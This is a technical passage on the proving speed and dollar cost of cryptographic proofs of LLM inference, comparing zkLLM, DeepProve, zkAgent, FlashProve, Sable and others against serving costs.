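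They also tried to speed up the code with four changes, including keeping the prover loaded between stages and holding intermediate values in GPU memory instead of writing them to disk. Some changes saved a second or two per layer and others added about as much, so the time for one layer at 1,024 tokens fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

More seriously, in the version of the code that Xia and colleagues tested, verification still succeeds if someone changes only the values of the weights, so it does not establish which model ran. The code also requires a live exchange with the verifier instead of producing a single file. A finished product would have to fix both problems, and its proving time could differ from all three figures in the table.

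### zkPyTorch's 150 seconds per token

Polyhedra later announced a proof of Llama-3 8B, a newer Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Polyhedra's *zkPyTorch* reports a proving time of roughly 150 seconds per token on one CPU thread. The compiler it describes, also called zkPyTorch, translates an ordinary model into equations, which Polyhedra's prover, Expander, then proves.

It is hard to tell what this figure measures. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review of published proving times, notes that the accompanying research paper describes no experimental set-up. The announcement doesn't give the processor or the length of the text. For VGG-16, a much smaller image classifier, Polyhedra reports 6.3 seconds per image in the announcement but 2.2 seconds in the paper.

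In its earlier post on Expander, Polyhedra reported that an inference with 65 tokens took 166 minutes to prove on one core, or 153 seconds per token. The 150 seconds is therefore probably an average over a short text rather than the time to prove one token on its own. Polyhedra also said the system was optimised for checking a single output token, so most of the 65 tokens may have belonged to the prompt.

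noze multiplies 150 seconds by 1,000 and arrives at more than 41 hours for a thousand-token answer, on the stated assumption that the cost per token stays constant. It probably would not, since work on the weights makes up much of the cost at only 65 tokens. A thousand tokens should therefore take well under 41 hours on the same core, but Polyhedra has published no measurement that would show how much less.

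The figure isn't directly comparable to zkLLM's 0.39 seconds per token either. zkLLM ran on a whole GPU and spread the work on the weights over 2,048 tokens, while Expander used a single CPU core and processed a far shorter text.

### Provers for smaller models

Two other provers of the period handle only models with well under a billion parameters. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) proved one inference of the smallest GPT-2 in less than 25 seconds, 185 times faster than an earlier system. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma 3. It reached 1,855 tokens per minute by spreading the work over several machines.

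DeepProve's reported speed has been reproduced more closely than zkLLM's. Xia and colleagues repeated one of the published tests on a similar CPU and got 57.1 tokens per minute, compared with the reported 64. But they could not get DeepProve to prove a 7-billion-parameter model on any configuration they tried, so its speed is weak evidence about large models. DeepProve matters here because it proves whole replies.

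### One proof for a whole reply

An LLM generates its reply one token at a time, but a single proof can cover all the tokens because the prover starts work once the reply is complete. Many cost estimates assume instead that each token needs its own proof.

Suppose that the prompt is "The capital of France", the reply is "is Paris", and each word is one token. The provider generated the reply token by token, but the prover has the complete text and can feed all six tokens through the model in one pass. At every position, the model ranks the candidates for the next token. The proof shows that the pass is correct and that the rankings agree with the reply:

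- after "France", the model's choice is "is";
- after "is", the model's choice is "Paris";
- after "Paris", the model's choice is the marker that ends a reply.

The single pass gives the same rankings as the original generation because a rule called the causal mask prevents each token from drawing on later ones. The values computed at "France" are therefore the same whether or not "is Paris" follows. If the model picks tokens partly by chance, the proof compares the reply with the choices that the random seed produces.

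A provider can't use this shortcut to insert a false token. If it replaced "Paris" with "Lyon", the pass would still give "Paris" as the model's choice after "is", and the verifier would reject the proof. The check on each token assumes the earlier ones are correct, but the check on the first reply token depends only on the prompt. If a provider changes any part of the reply, the check therefore fails at the first token it changed.

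DeepProve proves only that the finished sequence is correct, which takes much less work than proving each token separately. If each token had its own proof covering the whole text up to that point, a 2,000-token reply to a short prompt would need 2,000 proofs averaging about 1,000 tokens each, so the prover would process 2 million tokens instead of 2,000. The prover could instead keep the intermediate values from earlier steps and prove at each step that it had read them back correctly, but Gailly and colleagues note that modelling memory inside a proof, which DeepProve avoids, also takes a lot of computation.

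Xia and colleagues measured DeepProve by proving the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 on an A100 with 80 GB of memory, with and without a generated reply.

| Prompt tokens | Generated tokens | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 270 s | 12.66 MB |
| 64 | 32 | 352 s | 13.95 MB |
| 64 | 128 | 519 s | 15.25 MB |
| 256 | 0 | 509 s | 15.29 MB |
| 64 | 512 | 1,319 s | 18.14 MB |
| 256 | 512 | 1,465 s | 18.13 MB |
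| 1,024 | 0 | 1,278 s | 18.13 MB |

A text of 192 tokens, two-thirds of them generated, took about as long to prove as a prompt of 256 tokens. Texts of 576 and 768 tokens took slightly longer than a prompt of 1,024. The proof sizes fall into the same groups, which suggests that DeepProve pads each text to the next power of two. Apart from that padding, generated tokens seem to take about as long to prove as prompt tokens. If each of the 512 generated tokens had needed a separate proof of at least 270 seconds, the text in the fifth row would have taken more than 38 hours to prove instead of 22 minutes.

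*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents, which are LLMs that call outside tools such as a search engine and continue from the results. The record of an agent's work mixes text the model wrote with text the tools returned. zkAgent runs the whole record through the model once, and separate proofs attached to the tool results show that they are authentic. One run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds to prove and 0.28 seconds to verify.

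Wang and colleagues had to change how the integer model rounds its numbers, so that its scaling factors depend only on the weights. Some conversions to integers choose these factors from the values in the text being processed. In a single pass over the full text, a later token could then change how an earlier one is rounded, and the result might no longer match the original generation.

On a 512-token record with GPT-2, zkAgent took 0.40 seconds per token, 767 times less than zkGPT. That works out at about 205 seconds for zkAgent's one proof and 307 seconds for each of 512 zkGPT proofs. A single zkGPT proof thus took only about one and a half times as long as the zkAgent proof of the entire record, so nearly all of the speedup comes from making one proof instead of 512. (The 25 seconds that Qu and colleagues report for zkGPT is probably for a much shorter text.)

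Polyhedra also describes joining the prompt and the reply into one pass. Proving the whole sequence at once is therefore an established technique among LLM provers, and multiplying the time for one pass by the number of reply tokens gives the wrong proving time.

### The 23-day estimate

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) cites zkLLM's speed to explain its choice of a method without cryptographic proofs. For LLaMA-2-13B, it reports that zkLLM takes 986 seconds to generate a proof and 803 seconds to validate it. Multiplying these times by 2,000 tokens, the paper concludes that a reply of that length would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to validate.

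Both inputs come from the wrong rows of zkLLM's results. The 986 seconds is the time to commit to the weights, which the provider does once per model. The 803 seconds is the time to prove a pass, and verification takes 3.95 seconds. The pass already covers 2,048 tokens, enough for a 2,000-token reply and a prompt of up to 48 tokens.

| Task | Estimate by Ong and colleagues | One pass over 2,048 tokens |
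|---|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | not counted separately | 986 s, once per model |
| Proving the reply | 986 s × 2,000 = 22.8 days | 803 s, or 13.4 minutes |
| Verifying the proof | 803 s × 2,000 = 18.6 days | 3.95 s |

The proving estimate is too high by a factor of about 2,500, and the verifying estimate by a factor of about 400,000. Confusing the two durations raises the proving estimate by only 23%, from 803 to 986. The rest of that error comes from multiplying by 2,000. Ong and colleagues use the single-pass shortcut in their own method, in which the validator processes the prompt and reply together instead of generating the reply again.

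The corrected figure covers only a pass through the model. Sun and colleagues did not time a full proof that each reply token was the model's choice. Gailly and colleagues describe zkLLM as covering even less, only specific components such as softmax. Proving the token choices should add little work, however. For LLaMA-2-13B, it would mean comparing 32,000 possible tokens at each of 2,048 positions, or about 66 million candidates in total. The same pass involves 6.7 billion attention scores, each of which needs several lookups.

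A longer prompt would add to the proving time. A 1,000-token prompt and a 2,000-token reply, 3,000 tokens in total, would take about 20 minutes to prove if the time grew in proportion to the length.

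## What do the fastest provers of 2026 cost?

zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model. Two provers released in late 2026, FlashProve and Sable, handle larger models and, at their best, take 40 to 60 times less time per active parameter and token. FlashProve proves text from Llama 4 Maverick at about 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. Sable proves a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B, prompt and reply together, in 92.5 seconds on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000. Both are open source, and the models they prove are free to download, so other groups can repeat the measurements. A company called Attestable has published a similar speed, but with much less detail.

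### Proofs built on hashes

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that develops proof systems. In *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, Razzaq (2026) places it in the same family as the proofs that the Starknet network uses to check blockchain transactions. FlashProve and Sable commit to their data with an error-correcting code and a hash function, whereas zkLLM uses an elliptic curve.

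The code, called a Reed–Solomon code, makes small changes easy to detect. Suppose the prover wants to commit to the numbers 3 and 5. It draws the line 3 + 2t through them and continues it two more steps, which gives the codeword 3, 5, 7, 9. If it later changed the 5 to a 6, the line would become 3 + 3t and the codeword 3, 6, 9, 12, which differs from the original in three of four places. The prover hashes the codeword into a Merkle tree and publishes the top value. A verifier who then asks to see a few random positions is likely to notice any change.

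This works only if the prover committed to a codeword or something very close to one, which a proximity test checks. The prover repeatedly blends pairs of entries using random numbers from the verifier, halving the list each time until it is short enough for the verifier to read in full. The verifier checks at random positions that the prover blended the entries correctly. For Sable, Solberg reports that a list too far from every codeword passes each check with a probability of at most about 0.72. The verifier makes 153 checks, so such a list passes them all with a probability of at most 2<sup>−73</sup>. Before the prover learns the positions, it must also solve a puzzle that takes about a billion hashes. A cheat would have to solve the puzzle again for each new attempt, which lowers the effective error to 2<sup>−103</sup>.

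Hashing affects speed mainly by letting the prover work with smaller numbers. zkLLM's elliptic curve requires numbers of about 254 bits, but a hash function accepts data of any size. FlashProve uses 64-bit numbers and Sable uses 31-bit ones, so FlashProve has less need than Sable to guard against numbers wrapping around. Hash-based proofs should also resist quantum computers, which could break elliptic curves.

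One FlashProve proof contains about 2,000 sumchecks, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026). A design error would be easy to miss among so many parts, so the team proved the protocol's soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean to compare with the fast one meant for daily use, and the two agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The prover has not been formally verified. A mistake in it can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights.

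### How FlashProve handles 400 billion parameters

FlashProve converts another party's 4-bit version of Maverick into an integer model. The weights take up 232 GB and the GPU has only 80 GB of memory, so the prover keeps them in the computer's main memory and sends them to the GPU one segment at a time. The computer needs 260 GB of memory for this according to Solberg, and 290 GB according to Pogorelec.

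FlashProve proves only the computation in the experts the model used for each token, so most of its work grows with Maverick's 16 billion active parameters rather than all 400 billion.

It also waits until the replies are finished, then proves many requests together by processing the stored texts in parallel. Razzaq cites the project's performance guide for speeds at three batch sizes. Each request is a window of 1,024 tokens, the longest that FlashProve accepts. The other columns are calculated from these speeds.

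| Requests per batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch | GPU time per request | Picoseconds per active parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 s | 59 s | 3.56 |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 s | 9.2 s | 0.56 |
| 64 | 123.31 | 531 s | 8.3 s | 0.50 |

*Maverick* (2026) also reports 58.8 seconds for a single request. The paper is about a different checking method and happens to share its name with Meta's model.

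These times fit a simple model fairly well, in which each batch takes about 52 seconds, whatever its size, plus about 7 seconds for each request. The model predicts 503 seconds for a batch of 64, about 5% less than the actual time. Most of the 52 seconds is probably spent sending the weights to the GPU and opening the commitment to them. This fixed time is nearly nine-tenths of the proving time for a single request but less than a quarter for a batch of 24, so larger batches reduce the time per request only a little further. According to the guide, batches of 64 are unreliable on 80 GB cards.

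A provider can therefore get a proof within a minute, or pay for less than a sixth of the GPU time and wait nearly four minutes, plus the time it takes to collect 24 requests. Each request in a FlashProve batch gets its own proof, so a provider could presumably batch requests from different customers without revealing their prompts to each other. Sable's batches do not allow this.

### One token or a whole reply

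FlashProve's default policy checks only one token per proof, the integer model's first choice after the window. An auditor who wants to know which model is running could choose some texts and ask for the next token after each, with a proof. One token may be enough for that purpose, because the proof ties the whole pass that produced the token to the committed weights.

The policy is much less useful to a customer who has received a 200-token reply. To check every token this way, the provider would need 200 proofs, each for a window ending one token later than the last. If every window were full, the proofs would take about 31 minutes of GPU time at 9.2 seconds each.

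The optional policy avoids this by checking all reply tokens in one pass over the stored text, which should take close to 9.2 seconds of GPU time.

Solberg describes each token's test only as looser than the first-choice rule. A strict test would reject many honest replies, because providers normally serve a floating-point model rather than the integer one. FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit model had different first choices at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. If mismatches were independent and occurred at the lower rate, fewer than one in a thousand honest 100-token replies would match the integer model's first choice at every position. Replies sampled at random would fail even more often.

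A looser test also lets a dishonest provider pass off more replies from a cheaper model, because those replies often consist of tokens that the committed model also ranks highly. FlashProve doesn't check that the provider sampled tokens fairly, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply. The optional policy covers far more of the reply at almost the same cost, but it establishes less about each token.

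### Sable's proof of every token

Sable applies an exact test to the whole reply. The proof covers each generated token, the point where the reply stops, and any random choices, which must follow from a seed that depends on a number the client supplies. The test can be exact because the provider serves the integer model itself, so an honest reply matches the proof exactly. In a 4,096-token test, checking the random choices added only 304 lookups to about 108 billion and made no measurable difference to the time.

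Solberg, of MoonMath.ai, timed Sable on three Alibaba models. Each sequence was a prompt of random tokens followed by 16 generated tokens. Random prompts are a fair test because the prover does the same work whatever the text. Proving took 92.3 seconds with a prompt of ordinary prose and 92.5 seconds with random tokens.

| Model | One sequence of 4,096 tokens | Four sequences of 4,096 tokens | One sequence of 16,384 tokens |
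|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s | 253 s | 398 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 122 s | 486 s | 669 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 85 s | 182 s | 266 s |

At $2.50 an hour for the GPU, the 92.5-second proof costs 6.4 cents. The times are averages of three runs after a warm-up. The first proof after starting the program takes somewhat longer, 103 seconds for the smallest Qwen2.5 case. A new machine also has to compile the GPU code once, which takes about 24 minutes.

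Qwen3-32B is about the same size as Qwen2.5-32B but has 64 attention heads per layer instead of 40. Its 4,096-token proof needs 29% more lookups and takes 32% longer. The gap in proving time widens to 68% for a 16,384-token sequence, where attention is a larger part of the work, and to 92% for four shorter sequences. Solberg could not fully explain the last result, and the three runs used to measure it ranged from 462 to 512 seconds. Parameter counts alone are therefore a rough guide to proving time, even for ordinary models with the same prover.

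### Fitting the proof into memory and a small field

The intermediate values for a 16,384-token proof would fill several terabytes. Sable keeps only the values that pass from one layer to the next and recomputes the rest as needed. It goes through the model once to make the commitments, then works backwards from the last layer to prove each step, and finally rebuilds the layers again to reveal the positions the verifier asks for. Only one layer's recomputed values have to exist at a time. GPU memory use peaks at 37 GiB for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B and 72 GiB for 16,384 (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). A sequence of 32,768 tokens still ran out of memory on the 96 GB card.

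Sable's small field creates a less obvious problem with lookups. The proof adds one fraction for each lookup, such as 1/(Z − 19) for the value 19. In a field of whole numbers below a prime p, adding the same fraction p times gives zero, because p counts as zero. A dishonest prover could therefore choose a value that is not in the table and look it up exactly p times, and the fractions would cancel out. Nobody could make that many lookups in a 254-bit field, but Sable's p is only about 2.1 billion, and even its smallest full test involves more than 46 billion lookups.

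To prevent this, Sable divides the lookups into chunks of at most 2<sup>30</sup>, about half of p, and keeps a separate count of table entries for each chunk. No value can then occur p times in one chunk. For Qwen2.5-32B, a 4,096-token proof has 103 chunks and a 16,384-token proof has 726.

### What made Sable faster

The largest early gains came from keeping the GPU busy. At the end of each sumcheck round, the prover hashes its latest message to get the next random number. An early version did this on the CPU, so the GPU had to stop and send it data several thousand times per layer. Solberg moved the hashing to the GPU and removed other hidden waits. These changes cut the time to prove eight layers in a test from about 23 seconds to 16.

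Solberg then timed further changes on full 64-layer proofs of Qwen2.5-32B. The times in the table are in seconds, before and after each change.

| Change | 4,096 tokens | 4 × 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the GPU commands for one layer and replay them for the others | 133 → 106 | 322 → 310 | 503 → 497 |
| Compute each layer three times instead of five | 108 → 99 | 305 → 270 | 479 → 419 |
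| Smaller changes to hashing and data handling | 99 → 92 | 270 → 254 | 419 → 397 |

Replaying recorded commands saved a fifth of the time on the smallest proof but only about 1% on a 16,384-token sequence. On long sequences each command keeps the GPU occupied for longer, so it rarely has to wait for the next one. Cutting recomputations helped most on the larger proofs. Solberg also rewrote several arithmetic routines. Together with other changes to the GPU code, this reduced the GPU's working time per layer from 1.01 to 0.83 seconds at 4,096 tokens.

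A layout that produces smaller proofs and tighter security bounds raised the prover's time for 4,096 tokens from 101 to 108 seconds, but later improvements more than offset this increase.

Better code could still save up to about 60% of the time on the short text and 36% on the long one, if Solberg's hardware-based estimates (about 38 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 254 for 16,384) are right. Those estimates are only good to within a factor of two. Solberg also compared three of Sable's main routines with those of SP1-GPU, an existing library. Sable was faster on some tasks and SP1-GPU on others, so replacing Sable's routines with the library's would not speed up the prover as a whole.

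### Attestable's 53 tokens per second

The survey by Xia and colleagues lists another fast prover, from Attestable. In a blog post, the company reported proving 53 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with one request at a time. If all 31 billion parameters are active, that is about 0.61 picoseconds per parameter per token.

FlashProve proves 17 tokens per second on the same type of GPU when it handles a single request, at 3.56 picoseconds. By this measure, Attestable without batching would be nearly six times as fast. Part of the difference would come from the models, since FlashProve has to process the weights of a much larger one.

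The survey's entry does not give the length of the text, whether the proof hides the weights, or which reply tokens the proof checks, any of which could change the comparison considerably. Attestable's figure therefore suggests that other teams may have reached similar speeds, but it is not a good basis for estimating costs.

### The speeds compared

The next table collects the measurements. It counts only the active parameters of mixture-of-experts models and assumes 33 billion parameters for Qwen3-32B.

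| Prover and model | GPU | Tokens proved together | Picoseconds per active parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, LLaMA-2-13B | A100 | 2,048 | 30.2 |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 24 × 1,024 | 0.56 |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | H100 | not given | 0.61 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 0.69 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4 × 4,096 | 0.48 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 0.75 |
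| Sable, Qwen3-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 0.9 |
| Sable, Qwen3-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 1.2 |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 4.91 |

Except for Sable's mixture-of-experts result, the newer results lie between about 0.5 and 1.2 picoseconds per active parameter and token. FlashProve and Sable are even closer if the fixed time for each batch is excluded. An extra 1,024-token request adds about 7 seconds to a FlashProve batch, or 0.43 picoseconds. An extra 4,096-token sequence adds about 54 seconds to a Sable proof of Qwen2.5-32B, or 0.40 picoseconds. The match may be partly luck, because FlashProve also hides the weights and Sable's longer sequences need more attention work. Still, the two teams used different finite fields and models, so the match makes it less likely that either figure depends on an unusual test.

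The choice of GPU probably has little effect on that comparison. Solberg estimated that the main proving operations would take about as long on an RTX PRO 6000 as on one H100.

Hardware matters more in the comparison with zkLLM. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster on Qwen2.5-32B than zkLLM was on LLaMA-2-13B, but its GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100 and a faster clock. If proving time fell in proportion to the number of cores, better methods would account for the remaining factor of 11 to 18. The faster clock would lower that remainder, but some of Sable's largest sumcheck rounds are already close to the GPU's memory bandwidth limit, where extra cores do not help. Newer hardware explains a substantial part of the gain, but most of it probably comes from smaller fields, fewer lookups per attention score and better use of the GPU.

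News reports give larger factors, such as 杨's figure of 5,500 for FlashProve's gain over conventional approaches. Per active parameter, FlashProve is about 54 times as fast as zkLLM. A prover that had to work through all 400 billion of Maverick's parameters would be slower by another factor of 25, which brings the gap to about 1,300. The rest of the 5,500 must come from comparing FlashProve with a prover that was slower than zkLLM or made less use of batching.

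### What each system proves for that price

The systems also prove different things about a reply:

| System | Hides the weights | Reply tokens checked | Longest text tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | yes | none in the published timings | 2,048 tokens |
| FlashProve, default policy | yes | one, exactly | 1,024 tokens |
| FlashProve, optional policy | yes | all, by a looser test | 1,024 tokens |
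| Sable | no | all, exactly, including sampling and stopping | 16,384 tokens |

Sable's proofs would take longer if they had to hide the weights. Solberg plans to add a second proof, which shows that the verifier would accept the first one, and then further layers with zero knowledge. Solberg estimates that the second proof would add about 10% to the proving time, but most of this addition has not been built yet, and the estimate leaves out the outer layers. A provider with secret weights would also have to prove once that the weights lie within the range Sable assumes. That would take about 33 billion lookups, less than a twentieth of the number in one 16,384-token proof of Qwen2.5-32B. If these estimates hold, zero knowledge would not change Sable's position in the comparison much.

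FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, a length at which attention is only a small part of the work, so its speed looks better than it would on longer requests. Sable's 57% penalty for one long sequence instead of four shorter ones gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Nobody can yet say how FlashProve's cost would grow with length, because the released prototype does not accept longer texts.

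Song's FlashProve-Next, a separate design from FlashProve despite its name, has so far been timed only on smaller models or parts of a model. Neither FlashProve nor Sable is yet suitable for a company that wants to keep its weights secret and prove replies to prompts of several thousand tokens, however much GPU time the company buys.

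## How does proving compare with serving, per token and in dollars?

Using Sable to prove a 4,608-token request to Qwen2.5-32B, counting both prompt and reply, costs about 7 cents of GPU time. Serving the same request on a busy GPU costs about a tenth of a cent, so the proof costs 74 times as much. On a GPU that handles one request at a time, serving costs 1.4 cents, and the proof costs 5 times as much. Commercial providers normally serve many requests at once, so the 74-fold figure is more realistic for them.

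### What it costs to read a prompt and write a reply

During prefill, the GPU can use each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of prompt tokens. During decode, each pass through the model adds only one token, as the serving-software project vLLM (2026) explains, so a GPU serving a single request must fetch all the weights again for every token. For Qwen2.5-32B with 8-bit weights, that means reading about 32 GB from memory per token.

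Providers reduce this cost by batching, as *The economics of speculative decoding* (Finn, 2026) describes. When a GPU decodes several requests together, it uses each weight it fetches for all of them. Output per second rises with batch size until the chip reaches its arithmetic limit. A mixture-of-experts model needs larger batches to get the same benefit, because different tokens use different experts.

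Solberg measured both phases on an RTX PRO 6000 with SGLang, a widely used serving program, running an 8-bit floating-point version of Qwen2.5-32B. Each request had a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the measurements give these costs per million tokens:

| Requests served together | Prompt tokens | Reply tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.08 | $27 |
| 32 | $0.08 | $1.28 |

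Batching makes reply tokens 21 times cheaper but doesn't change the cost of prompt tokens, because prefill already applies each weight to many tokens at once. Even in a batch of 32, a reply token costs about 17 times as much as a prompt token.

Memory limits the size of a batch because the GPU must store intermediate values for every token of every open request. When Solberg served the same model with 16-bit weights, only about 19 of the 32 requests fit in memory at a time, and decoding ran half as fast as with 8-bit weights.

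Large batches also make each user wait longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results for Vera Rubin NVL72, a new server platform, from the November round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark. With five requests at once, the platform generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929 tokens per second but only 32 for each user, and one user in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. A provider that promises fast replies therefore has higher serving costs per token, which makes proofs cheaper by comparison.

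Some providers also use speculative decoding, in which a lighter component drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. This can make replies cheaper to generate but not to prove, because the prover already processes the whole reply in one pass.

### Rental prices and list prices

*Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives hourly prices from Massed Compute, a GPU rental company, as listed on 8 October 2026: $1.35 for an A100, $2.19 for an RTX PRO 6000, $2.73 for an H100 and $3.62 for an H200. Solberg uses $2.50 for the RTX PRO 6000, a price from CoreWeave, another cloud company. Using one price for all GPUs makes the provers easier to compare, and $2.50 is close to the going rate for the two chips that the fastest provers ran on.

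Rental prices approximate what serving costs the provider. What the provider charges is a separate matter. Willison (2026) lists prices for three small OpenAI models, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Prompt tokens | Reply tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | $0.05 | $0.40 |

Reply tokens cost four to eight times as much as prompt tokens, which fits the higher cost of decoding. Luna's price for reply tokens is slightly below the $1.28 they cost in Solberg's test. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's profit, because the company may use a smaller model, larger batches or cheaper computing.

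NVIDIA reports that better software cut the cost (not the price) of serving gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, from 11 cents to 2 cents per million tokens within two months, at 100 tokens per second for each user. NVIDIA is describing its own chips, but the figures show how quickly serving costs can change on the same hardware.

### Proving costs in dollars

The next table converts the published proving speeds into dollars per million tokens covered. The last column uses Massed Compute's price for the type of GPU in each test.

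| Prover and model | Tokens proved together | At $2.50 an hour | At the GPU's listed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, LLaMA-2-13B | 2,048 | $272 | $147 |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 | $39.90 | $43.60 |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | $6.24 | $6.82 |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | one 16K sequence | $13.10 | $14.30 |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | four 4K sequences | $9.00 | $9.80 |
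| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | $15.70 | $13.70 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 | $10.70 | $9.40 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | $16.80 | $14.80 |
| Sable, Qwen3-32B | 16,384 | $28.30 | $24.80 |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 × 4,096 | $7.70 | $6.80 |

zkLLM's cost nearly halves with the cheaper A100, but it is still about 10 to 16 times Sable's for Qwen2.5-32B. Among the newer provers, the choice of rental price changes the cost by less than 15%. Batching matters far more, especially for FlashProve.

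The table compares what customers of each model would have to pay for, not the quality of the provers. FlashProve is cheapest per token partly because Maverick uses only 16 billion parameters per token, half as many as Qwen2.5-32B.

According to noze's review of Attestable's launch, the speed of 53 tokens per second is for one sequence of about 16,000 tokens, and Attestable also reports 77 tokens per second for four sequences of about 4,000 tokens each. Sable's tests used nearly the same lengths. Per parameter and token, Attestable took 0.61 picoseconds on the long sequence and 0.42 on the shorter ones, 13–19% less time than Sable took on Qwen2.5-32B. Attestable calls its results early and expects large improvements.

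### The published overhead factors

Pogorelec reports that FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as serving across test runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The serving tests used vLLM to run an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. For those ratios to hold, each H100 must have served about 8,000 to 10,500 tokens per second, which costs 7 to 9 cents per million tokens at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

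These factors apply when FlashProve proves requests in batches of 24. If it proved one request at a time, it would take roughly 460 to 600 times the GPU time of the same vLLM server.

For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg compared Sable with an engine written for the project, which serves the exact integer model that Sable proves. Proving took 50 times as long as serving for one sequence of 4,096 tokens, 45 times as long for four such sequences, and 41 times as long for one sequence of 16,384 tokens. For the single 4,096-token sequence, proving took about 90 times as long as serving the 8-bit floating-point model with SGLang.

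The ratios for FlashProve (72–94) and Sable (90) use different baselines. Song describes FlashProve's baseline as prefill, whereas Sable's also includes the time to write the 16 reply tokens in each test. SGLang took 0.46 seconds to read the 4,096-token prompt and about 0.6 seconds to write the 15 reply tokens after the first, so 0.4% of the tokens took more than half of the serving time. Sable's 92.5-second proof took about 200 times as long as prefill alone. With four sequences in one proof, that ratio falls to about 140.

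FlashProve has the lower overhead relative to prefill, but the two provers take similar time per active parameter, so most of the gap must come from serving. SGLang processed the prompt in about 0.0035 picoseconds per parameter per token, while vLLM took 0.006 to 0.008 per active parameter for Maverick. A mixture of experts is harder to serve efficiently than an ordinary model, which makes its proving overhead look lower.

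### One request at two levels of load

A reply of 16 tokens is unusually short. Solberg's serving test, with 4,096 prompt tokens and 512 reply tokens, is closer to ordinary use.

Solberg did not time a proof for 4,608 tokens. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the proof would take about 104 seconds and cost 7.2 cents at $2.50 an hour. It could take longer if the prover has to pad the text to a fixed size.

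The serving time follows from Solberg's measurements. When the integer engine handles one request, it takes 1.24 seconds to produce the first token and then writes the other 511 at 27.5 per second, for a total of 19.8 seconds. In a batch of 32, all the requests together take 77 seconds, or 2.4 seconds of GPU time each. The same calculation for all three engines gives:

| Serving engine | One request: GPU time and cost | Overhead factor | Batch of 32: GPU time and cost per request | Overhead factor |
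|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable's integer engine | 19.8 s, 1.4 cents | 5.3 | 2.4 s, 0.17 cents | 43 |
| SGLang, 8-bit | 20.7 s, 1.4 cents | 5.0 | 1.4 s, 0.10 cents | 74 |
| SGLang, 16-bit | 25.1 s, 1.7 cents | 4.2 | 2.6 s, 0.18 cents | 40 |

The proof is the same in every row, and only the serving time changes. With a single request, the GPU spends nearly all its time fetching weights to generate one token at a time, so proving looks almost practical by comparison. In a batch of 32, the requests share the work of fetching weights, which shortens the serving time per token and raises the overhead factor to between 40 and 74.

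The 8-bit SGLang row is probably the best baseline for a provider deciding whether to offer proofs, because it shows what the provider would otherwise run. To use Sable, the provider also has to serve the integer model, which takes one more second of GPU time per request in the batch. It pays for that second even on requests it never proves. Part of that extra second comes from unfinished engineering in Solberg's engine, which reads prompts only two at a time and multiplies matrices with a routine designed for older GPUs.

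### Slow serving engines

Sable's overhead factor at 4,096 tokens is 17 for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B and 53 for Qwen3-32B. Proofs of the smaller model are somewhat faster, but most of the difference comes from a serving engine that ran it slowly, which makes the overhead of proving look smaller.

In Solberg's engine, Qwen3-30B-A3B is slower to serve than Qwen3-32B, even though it uses about a tenth as many parameters per token. It takes 201 milliseconds to write a token for a single request, compared with 38 for Qwen3-32B, and writes 131 tokens per second in a batch of 32, compared with 412. Solberg explains that the engine computes the experts with a routine borrowed from the prover, which is inefficient when a step involves only one token.

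Leaving out the reply tokens raises the factor to 41. That is probably still far too low, because the engine takes 2.06 seconds to read 4,096 tokens with this model but only 1.30 seconds with Qwen2.5-32B, which uses ten times as many parameters per token.

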